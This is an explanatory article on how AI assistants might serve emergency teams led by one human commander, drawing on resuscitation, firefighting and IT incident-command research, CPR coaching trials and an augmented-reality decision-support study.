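# AI assistants in emergency teams led by a single human commander

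## Crisis teams and their single commander

An AI assistant in an emergency team listens, speaks, shows information or carries out actions during the emergency, under a human commander who alone directs the team and makes the decisions. Hospitals call this person the team leader, while fire services and computer operations staff say incident commander. The assistant's designers have to decide whose orders it follows, when it may interrupt and what it should do when an order looks wrong. Human teams faced these questions long before any machine joined them, so their habits are the place to start, although some are well tested and others have hardly been tested at all.

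### Three kinds of team

Resuscitation teams treat patients whose hearts have stopped. They give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (chest compressions and breaths), electric shocks and drugs. Team membership varies by hospital. At one large Chinese hospital, according to *Call characteristics and factors associated with outcomes of in-hospital cardiac arrest*, the team consists of an intensive care physician, an anaesthesiologist, a respiratory therapist and nursing leaders. Lockhart-Bouron, Exbrayat and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric in-hospital life-threatening emergencies and cardiac arrest in France*, surveyed 181 French hospitals that treat children. Only 35% had a dedicated paediatric team for advanced life support, 61% allocated roles clearly and 44% designated a team leader. An AI assistant built to serve the leader would therefore fairly often be used in a team that has not designated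 one.

At a fire, crews work in and around the building while the incident commander usually stands outside and follows events by radio. According to the fire-service news site FireRescue1, McAniff, an early writer on fireground command, had rules that crews act only on orders that come down the chain of command, and that crews and command update each other on current conditions and needs every five minutes. At larger incidents, the commander also has a staff, including a safety officer with the authority to stop unsafe acts.

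Computer incident-response teams form when an online service fails. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, the incident commander keeps track of the overall situation and assigns responsibilities, while an operations lead uses technical tools to work on the fault. *Different Roles*, from PagerDuty, a company that sells software for handling outages, adds a deputy, a scribe and liaisons, though one person may fill several of these roles in a small incident.

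All three teams work under time pressure. The chance of survival falls by 5 to 10% for every minute without CPR, according to *Effects of team leaders’ position in cardiopulmonary resuscitation teams on leadership behavior* (Kern, Tschan and colleagues, 2023). Firefighters' time is limited by their air supply. Outages fit the pattern least well, since few of them kill anyone and the harm is usually lost time and money. All three teams also work with partial information. The resuscitation team may arrive to find a patient who was not on a monitor, the fire commander cannot see through walls, and engineers may face several faults at once.

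The team members may also be strangers. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) describes hospital emergency teams whose membership changes with every shift and rotation. Kern and colleagues say such teams need explicit leadership because strangers, unlike people who know each other well, can't coordinate without saying much.

### Why one person commands

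The modern doctrine of command grew out of wildfires in California that killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres over 13 days in 1970. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline by the programme that grew out of those fires, records that the agencies cooperated as well as they could but that poor communication and coordination hampered them. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* says that in those years too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, agencies used different words for the same things and lines of authority were unclear. The Forest Service judges that the worst problem was probably that nobody had stated clear objectives. Congress funded research in 1971 that produced the Incident Command System, a standard structure that agencies can use for a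 small daily incident and expand for a disaster.

A single commander results from combining two rules, unity of command and chain of command. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *NIMS Management Characteristic* defines unity of command as each individual reporting to only one designated supervisor. The rule is meant to remove the confusion that conflicting instructions cause, and an organisation with no single head could still follow it. In a chain of command, every line of supervision also runs up to the same place. According to the US Forest Service, "most incidents" have one incident commander; some that involve several agencies have a joint command.

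The other rule concerns span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* on that subject gives five subordinates per supervisor as the optimal ratio, but only as a guideline. A commander with too many direct reports appoints someone to supervise some of them. The rule limits the demands on a commander's attention, so an AI assistant that talks to the commander presumably adds to those demands, as a person would.

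Software companies later borrowed parts of the system. *The incident command system*, a training course on outages, credits a 2008 conference talk by the engineer Brent Chapman, "Incident Command for IT", with making the case that computer staff could learn from the fire service. Chapman went on to found the incident management programme in Google's site reliability engineering organisation. Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* counts 36 named roles in the full fire-service scheme, most of which technology companies never fill. They found the dedicated commander most useful. Google's *Incident Response* lists a clear line of command and clearly defined roles first among its basic principles. At Google, the commander also holds every position he or she has not delegated.

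The argument for a single commander rests mostly on experience, and the measured evidence is weaker than the manuals suggest. *Best Practices for In-hospital Cardiac Arrest Team Composition* (Lindkvist-Viggers, Carballo-Fazanes and colleagues, 2025), a draft review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, covers 37 studies of hospital arrest teams. Teams with clear roles followed the treatment steps more closely and made fewer timing errors, but effects on survival were limited or inconsistent. The review also gives some support to splitting the leader's job. When a nurse and a physician led together, the main leader's mental load fell and the team corrected poor CPR more often. *Exploring enablers and barriers to the use of chest compression feedback devices* describes two hospitals that already split the job this way, with one experienced physician taking overall responsibility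 and making the clinical decisions while a second group runs the compressions, breaths, shocks and drugs. In practice, then, a single commander has the final say but may delegate much of the leading to others.

### Why the commander's hands stay free

International resuscitation guidelines recommend that leaders stand back from the patient and leave the treatment to others. The reasoning, plausibly, is that a leader who is squeezing a ventilation bag is watching the bag and not the team. The original evidence was a 1999 observational study by Cooper, in which teams with hands-off leaders had better structure, cooperation and quality of resuscitation. Because the study was observational, it can't show whether standing back helped the teams or whether better leaders were more likely to stand back.

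Kern and colleagues compared two positions for the team leader in a randomised simulation trial with 143 doctors in 40 teams of three or four. Each team treated the same simulated cardiac arrest twice, for four minutes each time, with a randomly chosen leader. In one run, the leader stood clear and touched nothing. In the other, the leader worked from the patient's head, which offers a good view and is where leaders often end up doing the ventilation. The order of the runs was random.

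Hands-off leaders made more leadership statements than leaders in the head position (28 against 23 on average) and supplied more of their team's leadership talk (59% against 50%). The extra statements mostly assigned tasks or planned ahead. But treatment did not differ significantly in time spent on compressions, compression rate, decision making or error detection. The team's total leadership talk didn't depend on the leader's position either, which suggests that colleagues filled in when the leader was busy. In either position, teams whose leaders talked more spent more time on compressions, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

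Four minutes may be too short to show the benefit. Early in an arrest, the standard steps determine nearly everything the team does. A leader with no hands-on task is plausibly more useful later, when someone has to work out why the heart stopped. One simulation study in the review by Lindkvist-Viggers and colleagues found that a leader who also managed the airway had a higher workload than a dedicated leader. So the advice is reasonable, but the trial gives no reason to expect that following it will change results by itself.

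In side findings from the same trial, leaders made only 50 to 59% of the leadership statements but around 90% of the statements that took the team away from the guideline. About 60% of teams gave adrenaline too early, whatever the leader's position, and people rarely caught errors of any kind. An assistant that only carried out the leader's orders would have helped the team make most of those mistakes.

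### Crisis resource management

Crisis resource management (CRM) is the study and training of leadership, communication and the use of people and equipment in emergencies. It grew out of training for flight crews, which aviation now calls "crew resource management". Rogers (2024), in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*, explains that cockpit voice recordings, introduced in the 1970s, showed that most "pilot-related" errors were failures of communication, decision making and leadership, rarely of technical ability. Rogers traces the training to a 1978 crash in Portland that killed ten people, when a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel after the captain did not accept the crew's input and the crew did not press it. *The Tenerife moment in health professions’ education* traces it instead to the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, where the first officer doubted the clearance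 and the flight engineer raised a question but backed down. In both accounts, the lesson concerned the authority gradient, the difference in standing that can keep junior members from questioning senior ones.

*Use of Cognitive Aids* describes how the anaesthetist David Gaba brought the idea into medicine. Howard and colleagues then built a course on it, Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* outlines the course, which begins with instruction, followed by a simulated crisis in an actual operating room and then a discussion of the video.

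Lists of CRM principles can be vague. Parsons, Crichlow and colleagues (2018), in *Filling the Gap*, wrote theirs for emergency medicine trainees as things an observer could tick off:

- Leadership: someone identifies the leader aloud within the first minute, and the leader keeps the whole scene in view.
- Problem solving: the team says aloud which diagnoses are possible.
- Situational awareness: someone calls out abnormal vital signs within two minutes. Someone also sums up the situation and the plan for everyone to hear, which gives the team a shared mental model.
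- Use of resources: the members divide the tasks clearly, and any outside specialist gets a summary and a specific request.
- Communication: orders go to a named person who repeats them back for confirmation (closed-loop communication), and the team asks for its members' input and considers it.

Their own pilot had 14 trainees in four teams and no comparison group. Scores rose from 2.75 to 6 on a seven-point scale, but with so few teams the rise was not statistically significant.

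A better test, from Göttingen in Germany, is *Effect of CRM team leader training on team performance and leadership behavior* (Fernandez Castelao, Boos and colleagues, 2015). It analysed 45 teams of four medical students, all of whom had learned advanced life support. In 24 teams, the designated leader took a 90-minute CRM class while the other three members did extra technical practice. In the other 21, all four members did the extra practice, so both groups had the same hours of teaching. Each team then treated a simulated cardiac arrest.

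Teams with a CRM-trained leader followed the guideline more closely, scoring 37.6 against 31.4 on a checklist that ran from −37 to 60. Their leaders also addressed about 15 orders to a specific person, compared with about four in the other teams. The share of time without chest compressions was similar, at 27.8% against 29.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The amount of good leadership talk did not correlate significantly with either measure of performance, so although the class helped, the data don't establish that better orders were the reason. Aaberg and colleagues found that leaders' communication was associated with team performance in all eight studies they reviewed, but those studies were observational, so skilled doctors may simply be good at both.

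### A child in cardiac arrest, a house fire and an outage

In an invented case, a five-year-old girl who weighs 20 kg is in cardiac arrest in an emergency department, with a heart rhythm that a shock cannot treat. The team leader stands at the foot of the bed. One nurse gives compressions, a doctor manages the airway, a second nurse draws up drugs and a third keeps the record. The AI assistant has sound from a microphone above the bed, readings from the monitor and the weight that the girl's father gave. It can reply through a loudspeaker or a screen, but it cannot handle the drugs. The leader wants adrenaline (epinephrine in American usage) and says "two milligrams".

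The correct dose is a tenth of that. The American Heart Association's *Pediatric Cardiac Arrest Algorithm* (2025) sets 0.01 mg per kilogram, from a solution of 0.1 mg per millilitre:

0.01 mg/kg × 20 kg = 0.2 mg

0.2 mg ÷ 0.1 mg/mL = 2 mL

Djakow, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Paediatric Life Support*, give the same dose, expressed as 10 micrograms per kilogram. Both guidelines cap a single dose at 1 mg, so the spoken order is ten times the right dose for this girl and twice the maximum for any child. Giving the ordered dose would take 20 mL of the solution. The slip is easy to make because the correct dose is 2 mL and the order was for 2 mg. *Practice variability of epinephrine administration in pediatric out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* points out that dosing by weight also adds to the mental load of an already stressful job. If the nurse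 draws up 2 mL from habit, the girl gets the correct dose and nobody notices that the order was wrong.

The child's weight is an estimate. Djakow and colleagues recommend using the parents' figure when there is one, and otherwise a method based on the child's length. An error in the estimate couldn't justify the order, because even without a cap on the dose, 2 mg would be right only for a child of 200 kg.

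The rule on timing is less firm. Both guidelines recommend repeating adrenaline every 3 to 5 minutes, which Djakow and colleagues put at every other two-minute cycle. Each cycle ends with a heart rhythm check that should take less than five seconds, and a fresh person takes over compressions at least that often. But *Shorter epinephrine dosing intervals and one-year survival after in-hospital pediatric cardiopulmonary resuscitation* cites recent work that links intervals under three minutes with better survival to hospital discharge. An assistant would therefore have much weaker grounds for objecting to a repeat dose at two minutes and fifty seconds than for objecting to the 2 mg.

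In a house fire, for example, two firefighters are searching the upper floor while their breathing sets send air readings to the AI assistant outside. The assistant estimates that one of them has six minutes of air left and needs four to get out. The incident commander is on the radio with another crew and hasn't seen the reading. Nobody has given a wrong order, but the commander lacks a fact that is useful for only about two minutes.

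In the outage, an online shop's payments start failing ten minutes after a software update. The AI assistant can run commands on the shop's servers, including the one that reverses the update. The incident commander suspects the database and has told everyone to change nothing while the operations lead checks it. Reversing the update might end the outage within a minute, but it might also delete the orders customers have placed since the update.

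## Whether an AI is a tool, a team member or a leader

In the child's cardiac arrest, the AI assistant can hear the order for 2 mg of adrenaline, and it has the girl's weight. If it is a tool, like a pocket calculator, it gives the correct dose to anyone who asks, but a human leader who hasn't noticed the error has no reason to ask. If it is a team member, it points out the error without being asked. If it is the leader, it gives the order itself. The assistant's role determines most of what it needs to perceive, and who is responsible for the result.

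### What separates a team member from a tool

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, use a definition that Schmutz and colleagues published in 2024. A human-AI team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working toward a common goal, and the agent governs at least part of its own decision making, adaptation or communication. Read literally, this definition counts the automated defibrillators in airports as team members, though few people would call them that. They analyse the patient's heart rhythm, determine whether a shock would help and give a bystander spoken instructions for delivering it.

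Interdependence is a finer test, which Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, describe as how far each member's results depend on the actions of the others. They list four types. In pooled work, people contribute without interacting. In sequential work, one person has to act before another can. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time, and in intensive work the whole team acts together. Resuscitation is mostly intensive, since the people handling compressions, the airway and drugs all have to coordinate around the same rhythm check. An AI that only answers questions about doses works reciprocally with one person at most. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also makes interdependence central to designing machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates".

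Initiative is easier to observe. *AI is Here to Stay* (Kugler and Aichroth, 2026) describes four positions an AI could hold in a workplace. As a tool, it helps when someone asks. As a delegated agent, it does its own tasks without fresh instructions, within limits that people have set. As a team member, it also makes suggestions at any point, invited or not. As an autonomous partner, it has its own area of responsibility and may even lead. On this scale, the assistant becomes a team member when it questions the 2 mg before anyone consults it. Initiative can't be the whole test, though, because the airport defibrillator also speaks without being asked.

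It is harder to test whether an AI shares the team's goals, because it isn't clear what it would mean for software to share a goal. Hughes and Habli also raise this doubt. A designer can at least check whether the machine puts the team's task ahead of its own. For example, an assistant that keeps time should hold back a routine reminder while the doctor is placing a breathing tube.

Predictability and directability (the ability of others to change what the machine is doing) also often appear on such lists. Neither distinguishes a team member from a tool, because a hammer has both. They matter because a machine that takes initiative may lose them. A machine that adapts to its users and acts unasked is harder to predict than one that waits for instructions.

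### What a machine team player has to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) give the classic account of the conditions for being a team member in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. They argue that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to put the team's goals ahead of their own short-term ones, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. Team members must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and must maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge and assumptions. Skilled teams manage much of this through long experience together. Organisations with high turnover rely on explicit procedures instead, and hospital emergency teams are in roughly that position, as is a machine that joins one.

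Klein and colleagues turn these requirements into ten challenges for designers. Besides honouring the compact and being predictable and directable, the machine has to model what its teammates are trying to do, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret theirs. It also has to negotiate goals, treat plans as open to revision, help manage everyone's attention, and limit the time and effort spent on coordination. Some of these conflict in an emergency. For example, an assistant that announces everything it does makes its status obvious but also takes up the commander's attention.

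An assistant's silence can also be dangerous. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears its limit, and the pilots have to take over late and unprepared. The equivalent at the bedside would be an assistant that has stopped receiving sound from its microphone. Unless it announces the fault, the team may take its silence about a dose as approval. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had earlier reduced the problem to two basic needs in *How to make automated systems team players*: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

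In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compacts that people make. They guessed that future machines might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Much of that description no longer fits language models. The requirements still apply, but people may forget them more easily when a machine talks fluently.

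### The dispute over the word "teammate"

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) want people to stop viewing AI as a tool and see it as "a genuine teammate". Shaikh and Eppich agree because AI agents make recommendations, flag disagreement and adapt to what the team decides. They think clinicians who have only learned to use AI will be badly prepared to work alongside it.

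The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is prominent among those who think the word "teammate" misleads people about responsibility. A human teammate can share the blame for a bad decision, explain it to the family or lose a licence over it. Software can't bear any of those consequences, so people who call it a teammate may assign part of the responsibility to something that can't carry it.

Hughes and Habli instead complain that the term covers too much. They analysed 54 experiments from 53 papers on human-AI teams and found arrangements so varied that results from one may not carry over to another. The most common "team" was one person and one AI, in 34 papers, and the most common setting was games. Only six papers put an AI with more than three people, as a crisis team would. They add that the usual definitions give researchers no clear way to tell an AI teammate from a tool, apart from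 whether people perceive it as a teammate.

The two sides disagree less about command than they seem to. Kugler and Aichroth's AI team member leaves final decisions and responsibility with people, which probably meets most of Shneiderman's objection. But the choice of role still has practical effects. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 recurring arrangements of roles between people and language models in 113 papers, then tried them on real diagnostic cases. It found that the choice of arrangement could change both the model's output and the decision. A hospital that sets up its assistant as a second opinion may get different advice from one that sets it up as a calculator, even if both use the same model. It seems sensible to hold an AI assistant to a team member's standards when designing its behaviour, but to treat it as equipment when deciding who is responsible.

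### The argument that the AI should lead

Some people would go further and put the AI in command. The argument for this runs:

1. An AI system knows the emergency guidelines better than the people present and applies them more reliably.
2. In an emergency, the right thing to do is nearly always what the guideline recommends.
3. Whoever is most likely to give the right orders should be in command.
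4. So the AI should be in command.

This argument has some merit, because in the trial by Kern and colleagues, human leaders made most of the statements that caused their teams to depart from the guideline.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from emergency phone calls in which a dispatcher coaches a bystander through CPR. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a 2026 study of ChatCPR, an AI agent that gives the same coaching. The researchers first tested general-purpose models on simulated emergencies, including drownings and a collapse while jogging, with patients from toddlers to the elderly. A checklist covered basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The models scored from 79% (Gemini) to 97% (Grok and Claude) on the basic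 steps and from 61% (Llama) to 75% (ChatGPT) on the advanced ones.

The team then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and revised it to fix the failures they had seen. The main comparison used 12 recorded 911 calls in which dispatchers had given CPR instructions.

| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, simulated emergencies (average) | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR, simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
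| Dispatchers, recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, recorded calls | 100% | 99% |

The perfect score on the simulations means little, because the developers had already used those scenarios to find and fix faults. The recorded calls are a better test because they were a separate set. John Ayers, who co-led the study, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the comparison was blind and that ChatCPR missed only one item, when it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order in one call.

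Still, the dispatchers were coaching frightened people while handling the rest of the call. ChatCPR responded to emergencies that were already over, so no caller had to understand or follow its instructions. The checklist also didn't measure how well anyone performed chest compressions, because it scored only what the coach said. Complete instructions may even take longer to give, and Ayers notes that compressions already start nearly three minutes into a typical call.

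*Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"* (Cohen, 2026) describes a broader test that Hurley and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote a short case for each of seven emergencies in the Stanford Emergency Manual, a set of crisis checklists for operating theatres, and gave the cases to 22 language models. Each model had to answer as an anaesthetist would, by identifying the emergency, listing the urgent steps and planning for what was likely to happen next. Three of the researchers marked the answers and took off points for harmful advice.

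The models did best on two forms of cardiac arrest, asystole (no electrical activity in the heart) and pulseless ventricular tachycardia. They did worse on a fire in the patient's airway and on poisoning by local anaesthetic. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest and Meta's Llama 3.2 lowest. Models with extra medical training did worse than the larger general models they were based on. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and the leading models are now far stronger, so the weak results on rarer emergencies may no longer hold. For cardiac arrest, the first premise is probably true.

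### Why knowing the guideline is not enough to lead

The second premise is convincing early in a cardiac arrest but less so once the team has to look for the cause. Even the standard steps depend on facts about the patient. A flat line on the monitor may mean asystole or a loose electrode, and the team has to check which before it can apply the guideline. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot in a simulated diabetic emergency could recite the guidelines correctly but lacked the context to use them well.

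An AI's lack of information is a bigger problem in some emergencies than in others. The assistant at the girl's bedside can't see whether the compressions are deep enough or how much adrenaline is in the syringe. A fire commander already depends on radio reports, so an AI with the same radio traffic and the crews' air readings might know nearly as much. In the outage, most of the relevant facts are already in the computer logs, which an AI can read much faster than any engineer, so software outages are the best case for an AI commander if access to facts is all that counts.

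Lacking hands does not disqualify an AI from leading, because resuscitation guidelines already advise leaders to keep their hands off the patient. However, a human leader at the foot of the bed can see who is tiring and who is free, and can make eye contact with someone before giving an order. An AI would need cameras and a way to make clear whom it was addressing. Engineers may well solve both problems.

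Responsibility is the harder problem. Kugler and Aichroth point out that people remain legally and ethically responsible even when an AI holds the leading position. A responsible person who lets the AI's orders through unchecked must answer for decisions he or she never made, while one who checks each order before the team acts on it is the commander again. The law is unsettled even for AI coaching over the phone. UC San Diego notes that American bystanders who give CPR have strong legal protection, but that no one has yet addressed how it applies when an AI helps them. Ayers raises the same question about the companies that develop and deploy such systems.

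Legislatures could change this, for instance by making hospitals liable for whatever their AI systems order. If trials showed that teams led by an AI saved clearly more patients, the old rules would be hard to defend. Such evidence is a long way off, since the AI managed others in only two of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli analysed and advised others in 32.

The third premise also leaves out the possibility that a team can benefit from good advice without putting the adviser in charge. That works only if people act on the advice, and they don't always. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial covering 5,242 emergency calls, in which a model monitored the calls and could alert dispatchers to a suspected arrest. The model recognised more arrests than dispatchers did alone, yet its alerts did not significantly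 improve the dispatchers' own recognition. This is perhaps the best evidence advocates of AI leadership could cite, but it is equally a reason to design better alerts, a much smaller change than replacing the commander.

### The subordinate roles on offer

Monzani and colleagues propose that AI should calculate fluid rates, flag abnormal laboratory results or serve as an interactive checklist. An AI could also take on other supporting jobs that human crisis teams already have, such as keeping the record or dealing with outsiders.

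| Role | What it must perceive | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Timekeeper | When each cycle started and when the team gave each drug | An early or late dose or rhythm check, which anyone watching the clock can catch |
| Recorder | Who ordered what, and what the team then did | A false record, which can lead to a repeated or missing dose later |
| Dose calculator | The order, the patient's weight, the drug and its concentration | An overdose or underdose within seconds |
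| Checklist reader | Which emergency this is, and which steps the team has completed | A skipped step, or a confident reading of the wrong list |
| Lookout | Every relevant reading, and what the commander already knows | A missed danger, or false alarms that use up attention |
| Liaison | What outsiders need to know, and what the commander wants them to know | Help that arrives late, or a wrong message to a family or to customers |

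The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to its risk. Calculating a child's dose is simple arithmetic, but a mistake reaches the patient almost at once. Errors in the record can stay hidden until someone relies on them, so keeping it is riskier than it looks. Suppose the spoken order is for ten times the correct dose, but the nurse draws up the correct 2 mL from habit. An assistant that treats the order as the dose given will record an overdose that never happened, and the next doctor may hold back adrenaline because of it. To keep an accurate record, the assistant has to detect what was given as well as what was ordered, and a microphone alone does this poorly.

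The AI would help the girl most as a dose calculator, provided it checks orders as they are spoken. It already has her weight, and it needs the concentration of the solution only to convert milligrams into millilitres. If it mishears "point two" as "two", the false alarm delays the team by a few seconds. Missing a real tenfold error would do far more harm, so it should lean toward speaking up.

At the house fire, the assistant acts as a lookout. To be useful, it has to combine the air reading with an estimate of the way out, and recognise that the commander hasn't seen the figure. A missed warning could kill a firefighter. Over time, a commander who gets used to reliable warnings may also stop asking crews about their air, leaving nobody checking it when a sensor fails.

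During the outage, the assistant can do several jobs at once. As recorder, it can show that payments began to fail ten minutes after the update. As lookout, it can point out that this timing fits a problem with the update at least as well as one with the database. As liaison, it can draft a notice to customers for the commander to approve. But the logs can't determine how many lost customer orders are acceptable in exchange for a faster recovery. The commander has to decide that for the company, even if the assistant understands the servers better than anyone on the call.

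## What happened when teams gained a new member, human or machine

An AI assistant that keeps time or checks doses takes over work that someone in the team was already doing, or should have been doing. Few experiments have tested whether this helps crisis teams. But hospitals have tried giving similar work to a person in a new role, and those trials are the closest comparison available.

### The CPR coach

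Lauridsen, Bürgstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation coaching for resuscitation teams* that fewer than 40% of hospital teams' chest compressions are at the recommended depth, even when a device measures each one and displays the result. Some hospitals have responded by making one team member the CPR coach, who watches the display, tells the person compressing to push deeper or slow down, and coordinates the pauses for shocks and rhythm checks. An AI assistant that monitored one thing and spoke up about it would do much the same job.

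In *Optimizing CPR performance with CPR coaching for pediatric cardiac arrest*, Cheng, Duff and colleagues (2018) tested the role of CPR coach with 40 teams of five from four hospitals. Each team treated a simulated child for 18 minutes. All teams had a CPR feedback device, and half also had a coach with an hour's training. In coached teams, 63% of compressions were excellent, compared with 31% in uncoached teams, and the pause around each shock was nearly four seconds shorter. The coach replaced the bedside nurse, so extra staff can't explain the gain.

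Coaching also changed who talked. A later analysis of the same trial, which Lauridsen and colleagues summarise, counted the words people spoke per minute. The coach's rate can be calculated by subtraction.

| Words per minute | With a coach | Without a coach |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | 70.2 | 88.4 |
| Coach | about 59 | – |
| Everyone else | 30.4 | 45.6 |
| Whole team | 160 | 134 |

The coach took over some of the leader's talking, but the team as a whole spoke roughly 20% more. People also asked fewer questions, perhaps because the coach was already giving them the answers or because there were fewer pauses in which to ask.

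Leaders didn't find the work easier, though. They rated their workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Scores averaged 52.7 with a coach and 54.1 without, a difference well within chance. Lauridsen and colleagues suggest that leading a resuscitation may be so demanding that the score hardly changes, or that leaders turned their attention from the compressions to the cause of the arrest. If they did, the coach helped in a way the questionnaire doesn't measure. Coached teams did follow the guideline somewhat more closely, scoring 73.4 against 68.3.

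Mormando, Capogna and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of CPR coach presence and position*, found no clear benefit from a CPR coach among less experienced doctors. They randomised 42 teams of trainees in Padua to have a coach who stood by the defibrillator, a coach who moved around freely, or no coach. The coaches again had an hour's training and a feedback device, and took a colleague's place. Each team spent ten minutes treating an adult manikin in asystole. The leaders' average scores were the same in all three groups, and the teams' clinical performance did not differ significantly.

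The trial's main aim was to show that leaders performed equally well with and without a coach, which takes more than failing to find a difference. The groups counted as equivalent if the group a leader was in explained less than 10% of the variation in scores, which still allows for a modest effect. (A table in the paper gives the limit as 1%, but the published averages and p-values fit 10%.)

The result for compressions is harder to interpret. The manikin's software gave teams one point for each of four targets they met, a coarser measure than the percentage of good compressions that Cheng and colleagues used. The median was 3 points with either kind of coach and 2 without, so the trial may have missed a real improvement. Mormando and colleagues suspect that their trainees were already overloaded and that a coach who was not fully included in the team's communication may have confused them.

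A pilot trial in the review by Lauridsen and colleagues suggests that successful coaching also depends on having a measurement to read out. Its 13 teams had no feedback device, and the coaches were experienced nurses without training in the role. The coached teams got a board under the patient's back sooner (22 seconds versus 55) but otherwise did no better. Without a measurement, a coach has to judge compressions by eye, which anyone else in the room can do. The AI assistant at the girl's bedside would be even less able to judge them, because it has only a microphone and the monitor's readings.

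Lauridsen, Bürgstein and colleagues (2024), in *CPR Coaching during adult and pediatric cardiac arrest*, drafted an international recommendation that hospitals with enough staff consider using a CPR coach. They called the recommendation weak and the evidence very uncertain, since five of the seven studies they found came from a single trial.

### A nurse who shares the lead

A nursing team leader can take over more of the doctor's work than a coach does. The nurse typically runs the standard cycle of compressions, shocks and drugs, which leaves the doctor free to investigate why the heart stopped. In *Cardiac Arrest Nurse Leadership (CANLEAD) trial*, Pallas, Smiles and Zhang (2021) tested the role in 20 simulated adult arrests in two Australian emergency departments. They randomly assigned teams either to keep the usual roles or to add a nursing leader alongside the medical leader.

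Medical leaders rated their workload at 238 with a nursing leader and 306 without one. These totals are evidently not on the usual scale of 0 to 100, but if they are sums of six ratings out of 100, the difference is about 11 points on that scale. Teams with a nursing leader also attached the defibrillator sooner (after 23.5 seconds rather than 59), corrected poor compressions in about half the time, and addressed reversible causes of the arrest sooner (after 107 seconds rather than 210). The last result is perhaps the most important, because the nurse was supposed to free the doctor to look for the cause.

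The nursing leader lowered the doctor's workload and the coach didn't, probably because the nursing leader took on a bigger job. With a coach, the doctor still has to run the cycle, keep track of the drugs and direct everyone else. But the trial was small, and the doctors knew which group they were in when they rated their workload, so their expectations may explain part of the drop.

If the explanation is right, an AI assistant would relieve the girl's team leader more by timing the whole cycle than by watching one reading. It would announce each rhythm check, each change of the person giving compressions and each dose of adrenaline as it came due. Because it would be telling people what to do every minute or so, the assistant would come close to leading the team.

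### A rule-following system in simulated child arrests

Researchers in Geneva and Calgary developed and tested InterFACE-AR, a system for teams treating children in cardiac arrest. A nurse enters events on a tablet as they happen, and a server uses the treatment guideline to determine the next step. Its output appears on a 65-inch wall screen and in two augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view of the room. The team leader sees current and upcoming tasks, timers, drug information and a list of reversible causes. The medication nurse sees which drugs to prepare and in what dose. The system follows rules and can't hold a conversation, so some people wouldn't call it AI, but it does the jobs of a timekeeper, checklist reader and dose calculator.

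Siebert, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest*, compared augmented reality decision support with a printed pocket card of the guideline. They randomised 18 teams (54 participants). Each team's three participants, a leader and two nurses, worked with three actors who gave and coached chest compressions and managed the airway. Teams spent 12 minutes treating a manikin that represented a child with dangerously high potassium. Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, analysed workload and teamwork in the same sessions.

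| | InterFACE-AR | Pocket card | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first adrenaline | 97 seconds | 114 seconds | No |
| Intervals between doses outside 3 to 5 minutes | 2 of 19 | 9 of 21 | Yes |
| Time to first shock | 103 seconds | 84 seconds | No |
| Leader's workload (0 to 100) | 47.2 | 62.2 | Yes |
| Teamwork (maximum 54) | 39.2 | 35.8 | Yes |
| Leadership (maximum 61) | 55.8 | 55.7 | No |

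The trial could easily have missed a useful gain in the time to first adrenaline. Siebert and colleagues planned for enough teams to detect a saving of 35 seconds, but the times varied more than they had assumed. Their data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 51 seconds faster to 17 seconds slower. Both groups also gave the first dose in under two minutes on average, which left little room for improvement.

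The better spacing of later doses is partly built into the system, which ran a fixed four-minute timer. Four minutes is in the middle of the recommended window, so any team that followed the timer would also follow the guideline. The timer is still useful, because the teams with the card had the same rule in front of them and drifted from it. But the best interval is not settled, and teams following a timer would keep to a poor interval just as consistently.

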